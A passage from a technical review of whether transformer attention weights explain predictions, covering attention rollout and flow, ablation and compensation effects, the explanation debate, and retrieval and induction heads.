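In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) measured how quickly this happens. They trained a transformer with six layers of eight heads to predict whether the next verb in a sentence would be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the right answer depends on "key", while "cabinets" suggests the wrong one. The model was right 96 per cent of the time. Like BERT, it classified the text from a special marker, so they ranked the tokens by the weight this marker gave each one, averaged over heads. They compared this ranking with a leave-one-out ranking, made by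 replacing each token in turn with an unknown-word marker. The table shows the Spearman rank correlation, averaged over 2,000 sentences, for the weights and for two methods of tracing them back to the input.

| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Attention rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
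| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The first layer's weights agree fairly well with leave-one-out, but the agreement almost disappears in the second layer. Abnar and Zuidema found that, in the examples they plotted, the weights above the third layer were nearly equal for all tokens. They suggest that the hidden states at that depth may all carry similar information.

### Tracing the weights back to the words

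Attention rollout treats each weight as the proportion of information that moves from one position to another. Suppose a text has two tokens, and each can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the first token always gives itself a weight of 1. The second token gives the first a weight of 0.8 in layer one and 0.1 in layer two. It also gives itself a weight of 0.9 in layer two, and by then its hidden state consists mostly of information from the first token. Rollout multiplies the weights along each path and adds the results. It therefore attributes 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82 of the second token's final state to the first token, compared with 0.1 from the layer-two weight alone.

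This ignores the residual connection, which carries each token's own vector past the attention step. Abnar and Zuidema allow for it by averaging each layer's table of weights *A* with the identity matrix *I*, in which every token gives itself a weight of 1. They then multiply the averaged tables of all *L* layers:

$$\bar A_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2} A_\ell + \tfrac{1}{2} I \qquad\quad R = \bar A_L \cdots \bar A_2 \bar A_1$$

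In the example, the weights on the first token become 0.4 and 0.05, and its share of the second token's final state becomes 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.43. This calculation assumes that attention and the residual connection contribute equally to each new vector. If attention supplied only a tenth, the first token's share would be 0.09.

Attention flow treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could flow from a hidden state back to each input token. The narrowest pipe limits each path. One path from the second token's final state to the first input token has capacities of 0.05 and 1, so 0.05 can flow through it. The other has capacities of 0.95 and 0.4, so 0.4 can flow through it. Together they allow 0.45. The same calculation for the second input token gives 0.6. Attention flow considers each input token separately, so the two results are not shares of a total, and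 they add up to 1.05.

Rollout and flow agreed with leave-one-out much better than the last layer's weights did, with correlations of about 0.7 against 0.29. But the first layer's weights already reached 0.69 without any tracing through the layers. When compared with gradients instead, the first layer's weights had a correlation of 0.53, against 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow in the last layer. A plain heatmap of the first layer would therefore have done nearly as well on this task. On DistilBERT, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews, all three methods correlated very weakly with gradients (0.09 for the last layer's weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow).

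Attention flow is also slow to compute. The work grows with the fourth power of the text's length, so doubling the length multiplies the work by 16. *AtMan* (2023) describes it as too slow for large language models. Rollout is much faster and remains in use.

### What rollout and flow leave out

Rollout and flow use only the attention weights, so, like the raw weights, they can overstate the contribution of a token that has a high weight but a tiny value vector. They also ignore the feed-forward networks and whether a token's contribution is positive or negative.

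A paper from physics shows how much one has to remove from a transformer before rollout describes it exactly. Zhang and von Delft (2025), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons*, built a small attention model to classify simulated arrangements of electrons. Let *X* contain the hidden states, one row per token, and let $W_1$ and $W_2$ be the matrices that produce the values in two successive attention layers. With residual connections, and no feed-forward network or normalisation in between, the result is

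$$X + A_1 X W_1 + A_2 X W_2 + A_2 A_1 X W_1 W_2$$

If both value matrices are the identity, this equals $(I + A_2)(I + A_1)X$, which is rollout apart from a scaling factor. Zhang and von Delft left out the feed-forward networks and normalisation between the attention layers, with almost no loss of accuracy on their task. Their value matrices were still learned, so rollout is not exact even for their model. A standard language model has a feed-forward network in every layer.

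The sign of the values can change the conclusion. In the two-token example, let each hidden state be a single number, $x_1$ or $x_2$. If the values are copies of the hidden states, the second token's final state is $1.72x_1 + 2.28x_2$. Dividing the coefficients by 4 gives the rollout shares of 0.43 and 0.57. If the values in layer one are instead the hidden states multiplied by −1, the final state is $-1.52x_1 + 1.52x_2$. The first token now affects the final state as much as the second, but in the opposite direction. Rollout still gives 0.43 and 0.57 because the attention weights are the same.

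One of Abnar and Zuidema's own examples has this problem. In a sentence that begins with "the article on" and continues with "large systems", their model correctly predicted a singular verb. Rollout and flow both highlighted "article" and "systems", although "article" calls for a singular verb and "systems" for a plural one.

For the same reason, rollout produces one heatmap per input, whatever the model's answer. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) describes rollout as reflecting how a vision transformer routes information more closely than gradient-based methods do, but notes that it does not depend on which class scores highest. If an inspection system labels a part "scratched", rollout gives the same heatmap for that label as it would for "dented".

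Another difficulty is that tokens in most language models can draw only on themselves and earlier tokens. Abnar and Zuidema tested a model without this restriction and warned that, with it, both methods would favour the start of the text. This happens even if no head prefers any word and every token spreads its weight equally over itself and the tokens before it. In a three-token text, rollout through 32 layers then assigns over 99.9 per cent of the last token's final state to the first token, even after allowing for the residual connection. As rollout traces back through the layers, any share that reaches the first token stays there, while every other token passes some of its share to earlier ones. Attention sinks would add to the effect.

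To adapt rollout to generative models, Abnar and Zuidema proposed correcting for the number of tokens each position can draw on. *AtMan* instead used only the weights from the positions of the answer. On SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, rollout had a mean average precision of 23.1, while *AtMan*'s own method, which alters the attention on parts of the input and records the effect, scored 73.7. On images, rollout produced large artefacts at the last two patches.

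*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore makes a narrower claim for the method. It uses words such as "influence" only for the pattern that rollout encodes, and does not claim that rollout follows exactly how the hidden states develop. This use is defensible, but it gives up the claim that rollout explains an answer.

### Solving a bracket puzzle with equal weights

Combining the weights of all layers is useful only if the individual weights reflect how the model solves its task. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that these weights need not do so, even for a task simple enough to analyse mathematically. Myopic methods are those that examine one part of a model at a time, such as a head or a matrix.

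The task uses Dyck languages, which are made up of strings of correctly nested brackets of several types, such as "[()]" but not "([)]". To predict which closing bracket can come next, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The obvious way to do this with attention is for a head to put its weight on that bracket, and earlier researchers had found such heads in trained models.

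Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can predict optimally without one. A pair of brackets that has already closed has no effect on what may follow, so the two brackets only need to cancel out in the second layer. For this, the first layer's vectors for the pair, $e_{\text{open}}$ and $e_{\text{close}}$, have to satisfy

$$(e_{\text{open}} - e_{\text{close}})^{\top}\, W_K^{\top} W_Q\, (e - e') = 0$$

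where $W_K$ and $W_Q$ are the key and query matrices, and $e$ and $e'$ are the vectors of any two closing brackets that could supply the query. The condition means that the opening bracket's attention score exceeds its partner's by the same amount for every query. The ratio of their weights is then constant, so the model can give them value vectors in opposite directions whose lengths make them cancel every time. Otherwise the weights are free to vary.

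Even equal weights satisfy the condition. If the values of the three brackets in the input "([]" are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), a weight of ⅓ on each gives the output (⅓, 0). The square brackets cancel, so a feed-forward network can determine from the output that only the round bracket is still open. The full construction also needs a starting token, and its values encode how deeply each bracket is nested so that the network can find the innermost open one. The heatmap is even, although the prediction depends entirely on the first bracket.

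The theorem assumes that the first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket, and that training minimises squared error. The proof that the condition is necessary also requires optimal predictions for texts of every length and a non-zero contribution from every token. The proof that it is sufficient uses a six-layer feed-forward network, which is much deeper than usual. A second theorem shows that closed pairs must nearly cancel in models that are nearly optimal on texts of a fixed length. Wen and colleagues argue that the restriction on the first layer does not weaken their conclusion, because a less restricted model has even more solutions.

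They also proved a result about weight matrices, which are a model's learned parameters, not its attention weights. Pruning a large enough random transformer, which means setting some of its parameters to zero, can make it approximate any given smaller transformer. Pruning can do this for two different target models and leave the same contents in a chosen matrix, so anyone who inspected only that matrix could not tell the two models apart. The proof concerns models made by pruning random ones, so it shows that such pairs exist but not that ordinary training produces them.

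To test whether training finds unreadable solutions, Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer on sequences of fewer than 28 brackets. All reached at least 97 per cent accuracy, but most did not focus on the most recent open bracket. Over 40 random starting points, the sum of squared differences between two models' tables of weights averaged 2.20 with information about token positions and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for random tables. When the researchers fixed the first layer as the theorem assumes and used one particular encoding of the brackets, the average fell to 0.24. Training can therefore produce similar weights even where the theorem allows many others.

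These models had also not fully learned the rule, because they did much worse on sequences of 400 to 500 brackets. Wen and colleagues improved performance on long sequences by adding a training objective that pushed closed pairs to cancel. Nothing in that objective favours a readable attention pattern, so the improvement gives no reason to expect that a better model would have more readable attention.

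Attention weights can also look meaningful when they don't explain how a model does its task. In a second task, a four-layer transformer trained to copy its input unchanged was over 96 per cent accurate. One layer attended mostly to closing brackets and another to particular types of bracket. Neither pattern explains the copying, which requires each position to reproduce its own token. The residual connections can do that without any attention. A one-layer model that was over 90 per cent accurate also seemed to attend only to closing brackets. Someone who saw only the heatmaps could easily have concluded that both models were checking whether brackets close. Another four-layer model had some heads with similar patterns and others that attended to the current position, which does solve the task.

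### Removing a head

A heatmap cannot show whether a head matters to the answer, so researchers remove heads and measure how the model's performance changes. Wen and colleagues discuss two 2019 studies that seem to contradict each other. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled heads in BERT and found that, for most tasks, the most important head in each layer did not tend to have an interpretable pattern. Voita and colleagues trained a model further while penalising the number of heads it kept. Most of the remaining heads had a recognisable function, such as following grammatical relations or attending to rare words.

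Wen and colleagues suspect that the two studies measured different kinds of importance. Kovaleva and colleagues left the rest of the model as it was, while the remaining heads in Voita's experiment could adapt through retraining as others were removed. But after retraining, the surviving heads may no longer do what they did in the original model, so their readable patterns don't necessarily explain how that model works.

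Even without retraining, later components of a model can change what they add when a head is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), which describes this behavior in language models, illustrates how it can hide a component's role. It uses an output $y = x + f$, where *x* is one component's contribution and *f* is what later components add. Suppose *x* is 3 and removing the component sets it to 0. If the later components always add −*x*, the output is 3 − 3 = 0 before the removal and 0 + 0 = 0 afterwards. If they add nothing while the component is present but add 3 when it is removed, the output is 3 both times. Removal leaves the output unchanged in both cases, even though the component never affected the output in the first case and was its only source in the second.

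### How much do later components restore?

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured compensation on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model should continue with "Mary". Some heads, which they call retrieval heads, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit, the score that a final softmax turns into a probability. Copy-suppression heads in later layers lower the logit of the name that the model is about to predict. The outcome is the margin by which the logit of "Mary" exceeds that of "John". After removing retrieval heads, Gupta and colleagues split the drop in this margin, *H*, into four terms:

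$$H = D - R - B - N$$

*D* is what the removed heads had contributed directly. *R* is the reduction in suppression, which happens because the suppressing heads have less to act on. *B* is the change in the contributions of all other heads and feed-forward networks, and *N* is the effect of the final normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, removing ten retrieval heads led to compensation of 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 of this and the other components for 0.51.

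They then compared Pythia models, all trained on the same data, at the point where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 logits. The table shows the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, and the largest, with 12 billion.

| Effect on the margin, in logits | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Weaker suppression | about +0.37 | about +0.05 |
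| All other compensation | about +0.18 | about +0.07 |
| Net change | +0.05 | −0.38 |

In the small model, removing heads that directly supported the right answer made the margin slightly larger. Someone running an ordinary removal test would conclude that these heads were useless or even harmful. In the large model, removing such heads lost about three quarters of their contribution. Compensation shrank with model size partly because there was less suppression to release. That suppression was about 25 per cent of the original margin in the small model and 5 per cent in the large one.

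Compensation also occurs when heads are only degraded. When Gupta and colleagues stored the parameters of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M at very low precision, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the margin fell by only 0.54. They deliberately used a poor rounding method, so the figures do not show what careful compression would do.

### Is compensation a reaction at all?

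In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that later components do nothing new to compensate when a component is ablated (removed). Some components already oppose the signal in the intact model, and their opposition weakens in proportion to the signal.

They tested this on four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons in the feed-forward networks accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal from these neurons in steps instead of deleting it. On their scale, λ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 when it no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when it has the value that belongs to the opposite statement. They then measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the verdict. A component that switches on only after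 damage should stay constant until the signal falls below some level. A component that always responds should follow a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Of the 81 components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. For 52 of these the slope was negative, so they contributed more as the signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at three values of λ, and the lines also predicted the contributions at two values in between, explaining 65 to 91 per cent of the variation, depending on the model. In GPT-2 Small, on sentences like the one about Mary and John, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule, all with a negative slope.

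This is good evidence against a switch for most of these components, although another smooth curve might fit as well as a straight line. The selected components had weights that promote or suppress words for true and false, so the proportion with a negative slope could differ elsewhere. In GPT-2 XL, more of the compensation came from components outside the suppressing heads. These might also have been responding in proportion all along, but a complete removal cannot show this because it tests only one point on the line.

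The scale also shows a problem with removing a component by setting its activation to zero, as many experiments do. Suppose a component has an activation of 6 for a true statement and 4 for its false partner, so the neutral value is 5. Setting the activation to zero then corresponds to a λ of −5, far beyond the signal for the opposite answer. If the activations are 1 and −1, zero is exactly neutral. The same procedure can therefore erase information in one component and add strongly misleading information to another, so the resulting drops in performance are not comparable. Using the average activation over a dataset avoids the worst cases but does not guarantee a neutral value for each text.

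Gupta and colleagues avoided the confusion with compensation by measuring a head's direct contribution to the final prediction, but this measurement misses what the head passes on through later layers. Ahmad and colleagues point out that this kind of measurement becomes less reliable the further a component is from the output.

The Pythia results suggest that compensation fades as models grow, and Gupta and colleagues report the same trend in OPT, another family of models. If this held generally, removal tests would be most trustworthy for the largest models. However, Zeng and colleagues found the reverse in the hybrid Qwen3.5 models, where the larger version was far less affected by losing the layers that guided its lookup. They compared the models by accuracy rather than by the margin, so the two findings are not directly comparable. For now, a small loss after removing a head is weak evidence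 that the head was unimportant, whatever the size of the model.

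## Does the dispute turn on what counts as an explanation?

Jain and Wallace agree with Wiegreffe and Pinter on many of the facts, but the two pairs reached opposing conclusions, partly because they mean different things by "explanation".

### One explanation or the only one?

Jain and Wallace hold that a heatmap explains a prediction only if the highlighted words were responsible for it, so they see a defect if a second heatmap fits the same prediction equally well. They warn against using highlighted words to construct "just-so stories" about a model.

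Wiegreffe and Pinter answer that people offer attention as "an explanation; not the explanation". They cite Rudin, who uses "explainability" for a plausible but not necessarily faithful reconstruction of a decision, and Riedl, who compares such reconstructions to the stories people invent to justify their past actions. If a plausible story is enough, a second story does not discredit the first, and the right test is to ask people whether they find the explanation plausible. Jain and Wallace did not run such a test, and neither did Wiegreffe and Pinter, who describe their experiments as proxies that work without human judges.

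Under this looser definition, a heatmap can count as an explanation even if it doesn't show why the model made its decision. A bank that offers "debt" as a plausible reason, for example, has not told the applicant why the model rejected the application. Rudin urges people to stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and prefers models that people can understand directly.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also claim, more modestly, that attention weights provide partial transparency because they show how a model combines its hidden states. This is true whatever the experiments find, but the weights describe only one step of the computation.

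### What the tests assume

Jacovi and Goldberg trace the disagreement to unstated assumptions about what it means for a model to reason in a certain way. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial training relies mainly on the "model assumption", that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process, so a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same predictions. Jain and Wallace's search relies on the "prediction assumption", that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, so two different explanations of the same decision count against the method.

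The model assumption is hard to accept as it stands. One program can add the whole numbers from 1 to *n* one at a time, while another computes *n*(*n* + 1)/2. They always give the same result, but faithful explanations of the two would differ. Similarly, if two networks make the same predictions but have different heatmaps, each heatmap may still describe its own network correctly. Jacovi and Goldberg listed the assumptions because researchers rely on them, and left their validity to later work.

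Heatmaps rely on a "linearity assumption" that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Suppose "good" adds 2 points to a review's score, but "not good" subtracts 2. Then "not" lowers the score by 4 points next to "good" and perhaps has no effect elsewhere, so its contribution depends on the other words.

An explanation simplifies the model, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail on some inputs. They consider further counterexamples unproductive and propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. A method might be faithful enough for one model and task, or for one group of similar inputs, such as the patients Jain and Wallace's classifier labels diabetic.

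A graded standard still needs a threshold, which depends on what the explanation is for. A heatmap that highlights the decisive word in 80 per cent of cases could help a developer look for bugs, but it would give one in five rejected loan applicants the wrong reason.

### Why use attention at all?

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) asked who the explanation is for. In many of the papers they discuss, the implied user is a developer who wants to know which words mattered most to a prediction. Such a developer needs a faithful explanation more than a plausible one, since the model may not reason as people do.

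Bastings and Filippova argued that such a developer should use an importance measure, which researchers designed for this purpose. Importance measures typically take into account the whole computation from the input words to the output, while an attention weight describes only one point in it. Attention is easy to extract, but computing a gradient takes only one line of code and an additional backward pass. They also found it ironic that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients, since those researchers could simply use the gradients.

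The developer still has to choose what to measure. If a model's score is 5*x* + *y*, with *x* = 0.1 and *y* = 2, the gradients are 5 and 1, so the score is more sensitive to *x*. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 0.5 and 2, so *y* contributed more to this score. Bastings and Filippova call the gradient sensitivity and the product saliency. A developer who wants to know which words produced a prediction is asking about saliency.

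But a method designed to explain a model can fail to do so. Chaszczewicz describes an experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues (2018) applied gradient-based methods to image classifiers that had random parameters or had been trained on random labels. A faithful method should produce different heatmaps for these networks than for properly trained ones. Only two of the methods fully passed both checks. Many of the others produced sensible-looking heatmaps of a handwritten zero for a network that classified digits no better than chance.

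Liu and colleagues found that, in transformers, the token ranked highest by one gradient method counted against the answer even more often than the token ranked highest by raw attention. Bastings and Filippova give a good reason not to use attention by default, but they endorse no particular method and acknowledge that some are unreliable, so the developer still has to test whatever replaces attention.

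Bibal and colleagues reply that models learn attention weights anyway, so it would be useful if the weights could also serve as explanations. They add that the debate has led researchers to develop more faithful forms of attention. Bastings and Filippova do not object to studying what attention does inside a model, and they accept that it may be a useful explanation for other users with other goals.

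### Can an attention weight be a cause?

Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, use philosopher of science James Woodward's account of causal explanation, which requires an explanation to show what would have happened if things had been different. One finds this out by changing the supposed cause and observing the effect. The change must be "surgical", meaning that other relevant variables stay constant. If A affects C both directly and through B, one has to hold B constant to isolate A's direct effect.

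Grimsley and colleagues argue that nobody can do this with attention weights, because the weights belong to a large system of interdependent variables that includes the model's earlier layers. They conclude that attention cannot causally explain a model's behaviour, whatever the experiments find.

Their standard seems too strict. They say surgical intervention is impossible when a cause acts only through other variables, since holding those variables constant would block the effect. But a light switch acts on a lamp only through the electric current, and flipping the switch still explains why the lamp came on.

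Software also allows cleaner interventions than most experiments do. When Jain and Wallace moved attention from "waste" to "was", the hidden states and the model's parameters stayed the same, so any change in the prediction had to come from the attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter object to this isolation because it separated the attention weights from the component that normally computes them.

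Two of the other points Grimsley and colleagues make are stronger. An explanation can be correct even if it is unintuitive, so a heatmap that highlights "was" is not necessarily wrong because it looks odd. And a causal chain does not explain much to a person who cannot keep track of all its variables, even if researchers know every link.

Grimsley and colleagues recommend that researchers look for non-causal explanations, such as mathematical ones. For example, the layout of the bridges of Königsberg explains, without citing a cause, why nobody can cross each of them exactly once in a single walk. Brunner and colleagues' proof that different weights can give the same head output is arguably an explanation of this kind. It applies to all heads of a certain size, but an applicant couldn't learn from it why a model rejected their application.

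*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) also holds that raw weights are insufficient evidence of causal importance, but concludes that researchers need to intervene directly by removing components and measuring what changes. This is more promising than giving up on causal explanations, although later layers can compensate for a removed component and make the results misleading.

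### What people make of heatmaps

If an explanation only has to be plausible, the evidence for attention is fairly good. Bibal and colleagues describe several studies with human participants. The annotators who judged Vashishth and colleagues' heatmaps agreed closely with one another, with a Cohen's κ above 0.8, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

Sen and colleagues (2020) asked people to highlight the important words in a text. The participants agreed with each other in about 70 per cent of cases. The attention weights of bidirectional recurrent networks matched their choices fairly well, especially for words whose importance the participants agreed on. This design is more convincing than asking people to judge a heatmap, because seeing the heatmap can influence their judgement.

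Mohankumar and colleagues showed people two heatmaps and asked which explained the prediction better overall, which included all the necessary words, and which left out unnecessary words. The researchers reported that their modified LSTM, whose hidden states were less alike, gave more plausible explanations.

Sood and colleagues (2020) used eye tracking to compare attention weights with human attention on tasks such as question answering. The weights were closer to human attention on easier tasks. Recurrent and convolutional networks performed worse when their weights differed more from human attention, but XLNet, a transformer, did not. A transformer can apparently answer well without weighting words the way a human reader does.

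Heatmaps can also help people work. Bastings and Filippova cite a study by Strout and colleagues (2019) that used supervised attention, which trains the weights to match words that people have marked as important. People completed a task faster with these weights than with random or ordinary ones. This training teaches a model which words people would highlight, but the model may still base its answer on something else, so the gain in speed is not evidence that the weights are faithful.

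Pruthi and colleagues (2020) showed how a plausible heatmap can mislead. According to Bibal and colleagues, Pruthi's team trained several kinds of model on gender-biased data, where the predictions relied heavily on words such as pronouns. They added a penalty for giving these words high attention weights. The models continued to use the words, but the heatmaps no longer highlighted them, and users wrongly believed that the models were unbiased. A model that mixes information between tokens can use a word without attending to it directly. For example, the hidden state at "surgeon" can record that the sentence began with "she".

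Technical knowledge may not protect people from this mistake. Jacovi and Goldberg cite a 2019 study by Kaur and colleagues in which even experts trusted explanations too much. Chaszczewicz cites a survey of clinicians who saw explainability as a way to justify their clinical decisions. If they use an unfaithful heatmap this way, they support a decision that the model may have based on quite different information. Grimsley and colleagues warn that people who want to reverse a decision may waste effort changing factors that had no effect on it. For example, a loan applicant could spend a year paying off a debt that did not affect the model's decision.

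### Disagreements about words and about facts

Some of the disagreements in Bibal and colleagues' survey would disappear if researchers used more precise terms. For example, Clark and colleagues found attention heads in BERT that link verbs to their direct objects or pronouns to the words they refer to. Bibal and colleagues count these heads as a global explanation, but Jain and Wallace asked only about single predictions.

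Bibal and colleagues also write that attention appears to be an explanation in tasks such as translation, partly because altering the weights in those tasks greatly reduces performance. Jain and Wallace could accept that such models need their attention weights and still deny that the word with the highest weight is the reason for a particular answer.

Other disagreements are about facts, such as how much the attention weights can change before the prediction does, and defining "explanation" cannot settle them. According to Bibal and colleagues, Meister and colleagues (2021) found that training for sparse attention, which concentrates on a few tokens, generally reduced the correlation between attention and other explanation methods. Many researchers had assumed that sparsity would make models easier to interpret.

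How to interpret that result depends on a dispute about method. Jain and Wallace, like Wiegreffe and Pinter, thought that attention should agree with other importance measures if it is an explanation. Neely and colleagues rejected this standard. Measuring more correlations will not resolve this dispute, because the two sides disagree about what a correlation proves. Ninghao Liu and colleagues (2020) went further and argued that the debate had come too early, since researchers had no good definition of an explanation or way to evaluate one.

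### Testing a model in unfamiliar states

Most tests of faithfulness change the input or the model and measure the effect, but the change can put the model in a state that never occurred in training. Bastings and Filippova raise this problem for deleted words. Deleting "good" from "not a good film" leaves "not a film", and the output may change because the phrase is odd, not because the model relied on "good". Ju and colleagues object to hand-set attention weights for a similar reason, saying that a model with such weights cannot count as a trained model.

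The problem therefore affects both the experiments used to argue against attention as an explanation and the leave-one-out scores that might replace it. Wiegreffe and Pinter avoided the problem by training a second network to compute the alternative weights, but their result describes a different model.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, include this difficulty in their definition of faithfulness. An explanation is faithful only with respect to a particular kind of intervention and a tolerance ξ, and it has to meet two conditions. The first, agreement, requires it to predict the effects of the interventions:

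$$|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta} \ell_y| \le \xi$$

Here $\Delta \ell_y$ is the observed change in the logit of output *y*, and $\hat{\Delta} \ell_y$ is the change the explanation implies. The second condition, validity, requires that training has prepared the model for such altered states.

If an explanation implies that masking "debt" will lower the logit by 1.2, but the logit falls by 1.5, the explanation passes with a tolerance of 0.5 and fails with a tolerance of 0.1. The tolerance is one way to express the degree of faithfulness that Jacovi and Goldberg asked for, although someone still has to choose it.

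Raw attention weights fail the agreement condition even in the simple classifier with one attention layer. In the earlier example, "good service" and "horrible garbage" both have a weight of 0.3 but contribute 0.6 and −0.9 to the score. Removing the first contribution lowers the score by 0.6 and removing the second raises it by 0.9, and equal weights cannot predict these opposite effects.

The contributions predict both effects exactly, but this intervention leaves weights that sum to 0.7, which never happens in training. Renormalising the weights brings the model's state closer to those that occur in training. Removing "horrible garbage" then gives a score of 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86, so the score rises by 1.16 instead of the predicted 0.9. An explanation can therefore predict the effect of an invalid intervention perfectly and the effect of a more valid one less accurately.

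Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which built the language model Steerling-8B to meet its own definition. The model learns to reconstruct texts with a random share of the tokens masked, so masking a word to measure its importance resembles training. They report that its average benchmark performance is within about 10 per cent of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

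Masking can still understate a word's importance. If the context makes it obvious that the masked word is "not", the model can infer it, and the word will seem unimportant even though the answer depends on its meaning.

Madsen and colleagues set further conditions for calling a model "inherently interpretable". One is that the variables in an explanation are part of the computation that produces the output, and attention weights clearly meet this condition. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, argue on similar grounds that using attention as part of an explanation is justified when the goal is "architectural faithfulness", meaning that the explanation uses mechanisms known to be central to the model.

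Eggen and colleagues do not claim that attention weights are sufficient on their own. One of their methods multiplies each weight by its gradient, ignores negative gradients, and averages the products over all heads and layers. It then assigns scores to the tokens using Shapley values, a technique from game theory that divides a total among players according to what each adds to every possible group. The total comes from the attention products, not the model's output. They acknowledge that the scores are therefore faithful to the model only as far as this substitute captures its behaviour.

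## What can attention weights still be used for?

An attention weight is an exact record of one step in a model's computation. Researchers still use these weights in three ways, none of which relies on a raw heatmap alone to explain an answer. Some describe what a particular head does, then test the description by changing the head. Others combine the weights with further measurements to estimate which tokens influenced an answer. A third group gives the weights to a classifier that predicts whether an answer is wrong.

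### Heads that copy

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that copy information out of long texts. They hid a sentence in unrelated text, for instance one recommending a sandwich in Dolores Park as the ideal way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco, and asked the model about it. A head got credit for a token if the model was writing a token from the hidden sentence and the head's largest weight was on that same token in the sentence. The retrieval score of head *h* is

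$$\mathrm{score}_h = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

where *k* contains the tokens of the hidden sentence and $g_h$ the tokens for which the head got credit. A head that earns credit for nine tokens out of ten scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model and called a head a retrieval head if it reached 0.1. In models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families, only 3 to 6 per cent of heads did, while 45 to 73 per cent scored zero.

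The score does not prove that these heads copy anything, because a large weight on "sandwich" could be paired with a tiny value vector. Wu and colleagues therefore switched off (masked) the 50 heads with the highest scores, and every model's result on the hidden-sentence test fell below 50 per cent. Masking random heads had a much smaller effect. A model with some retrieval heads masked might mention the sandwich but omit the park, while masking all of them led to fluent but false answers, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge.

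Masking retrieval heads also affected the tasks that the description predicts it should. It lowered Mistral-7B-Instruct's F1 score by up to 23.1 per cent on questions about recent news articles. On general knowledge and mathematics questions, it had little effect when the model answered directly, but a large effect when the model first wrote out its reasoning and had to refer back to the text.

*From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) reports that retrieval heads can provide a training signal. The method masks a model's retrieval heads, collects answers from the masked and intact versions, and trains the model to prefer the intact version's answers. According to the paper, this improves how the model handles long texts.

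For a confirmed retrieval head, a heatmap can support the modest claim that the head copied from a particular position while the model was writing "sandwich". The head may still do something else on other texts. According to the description of HeadVis, a 2026 tool for visualising heads, in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a head's behaviour on a broad range of data can differ considerably from its behaviour on one dataset.

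Large attention weights are also a poor guide to which heads matter. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, asked ten models to name the main object in a photograph. Removing heads one at a time revealed little because in 80 per cent of cases no single head of LLaVA-1.5-7B accounted for more than 5 per cent of the effect on the answer's logit. They then removed many random groups of heads and fitted a linear regression that predicted the logit from which heads were intact. For every model, the regression explained more than 77 per cent of the variation on average. Ranking heads by their regression coefficients recovered most of the answer's logit with fewer heads than ranking them by their attention to the image. Heads that attended more to the image did not necessarily contribute more to the answer.

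### Why does a head attend where it does?

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Induction heads do this kind of copying, which takes two steps. First, a head in an earlier layer moves information from "Aunt" to the token after it, so the hidden state at "Sally" records that "Aunt" came just before. Then, at the second "Aunt", an induction head gives "Sally" a large attention weight because of that record, and copies the name.

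Induction heads were an early case where researchers backed up an attention pattern with interventions. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) proposes that these heads account for much of language models' ability to predict later parts of a text better than earlier ones. It reports strong causal evidence for small attention-only models, but only correlational evidence for larger models with feed-forward networks.

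"The model wrote 'Sally' because it attended to 'Sally'" is still an unsatisfying explanation. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, wanted to know why the heads attended to that token and not another. They first used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few components called features. Researchers can often label a feature by looking at the texts in which it is active. Because an attention score is a product of a query and a key, the score splits into one term for each pair of features:

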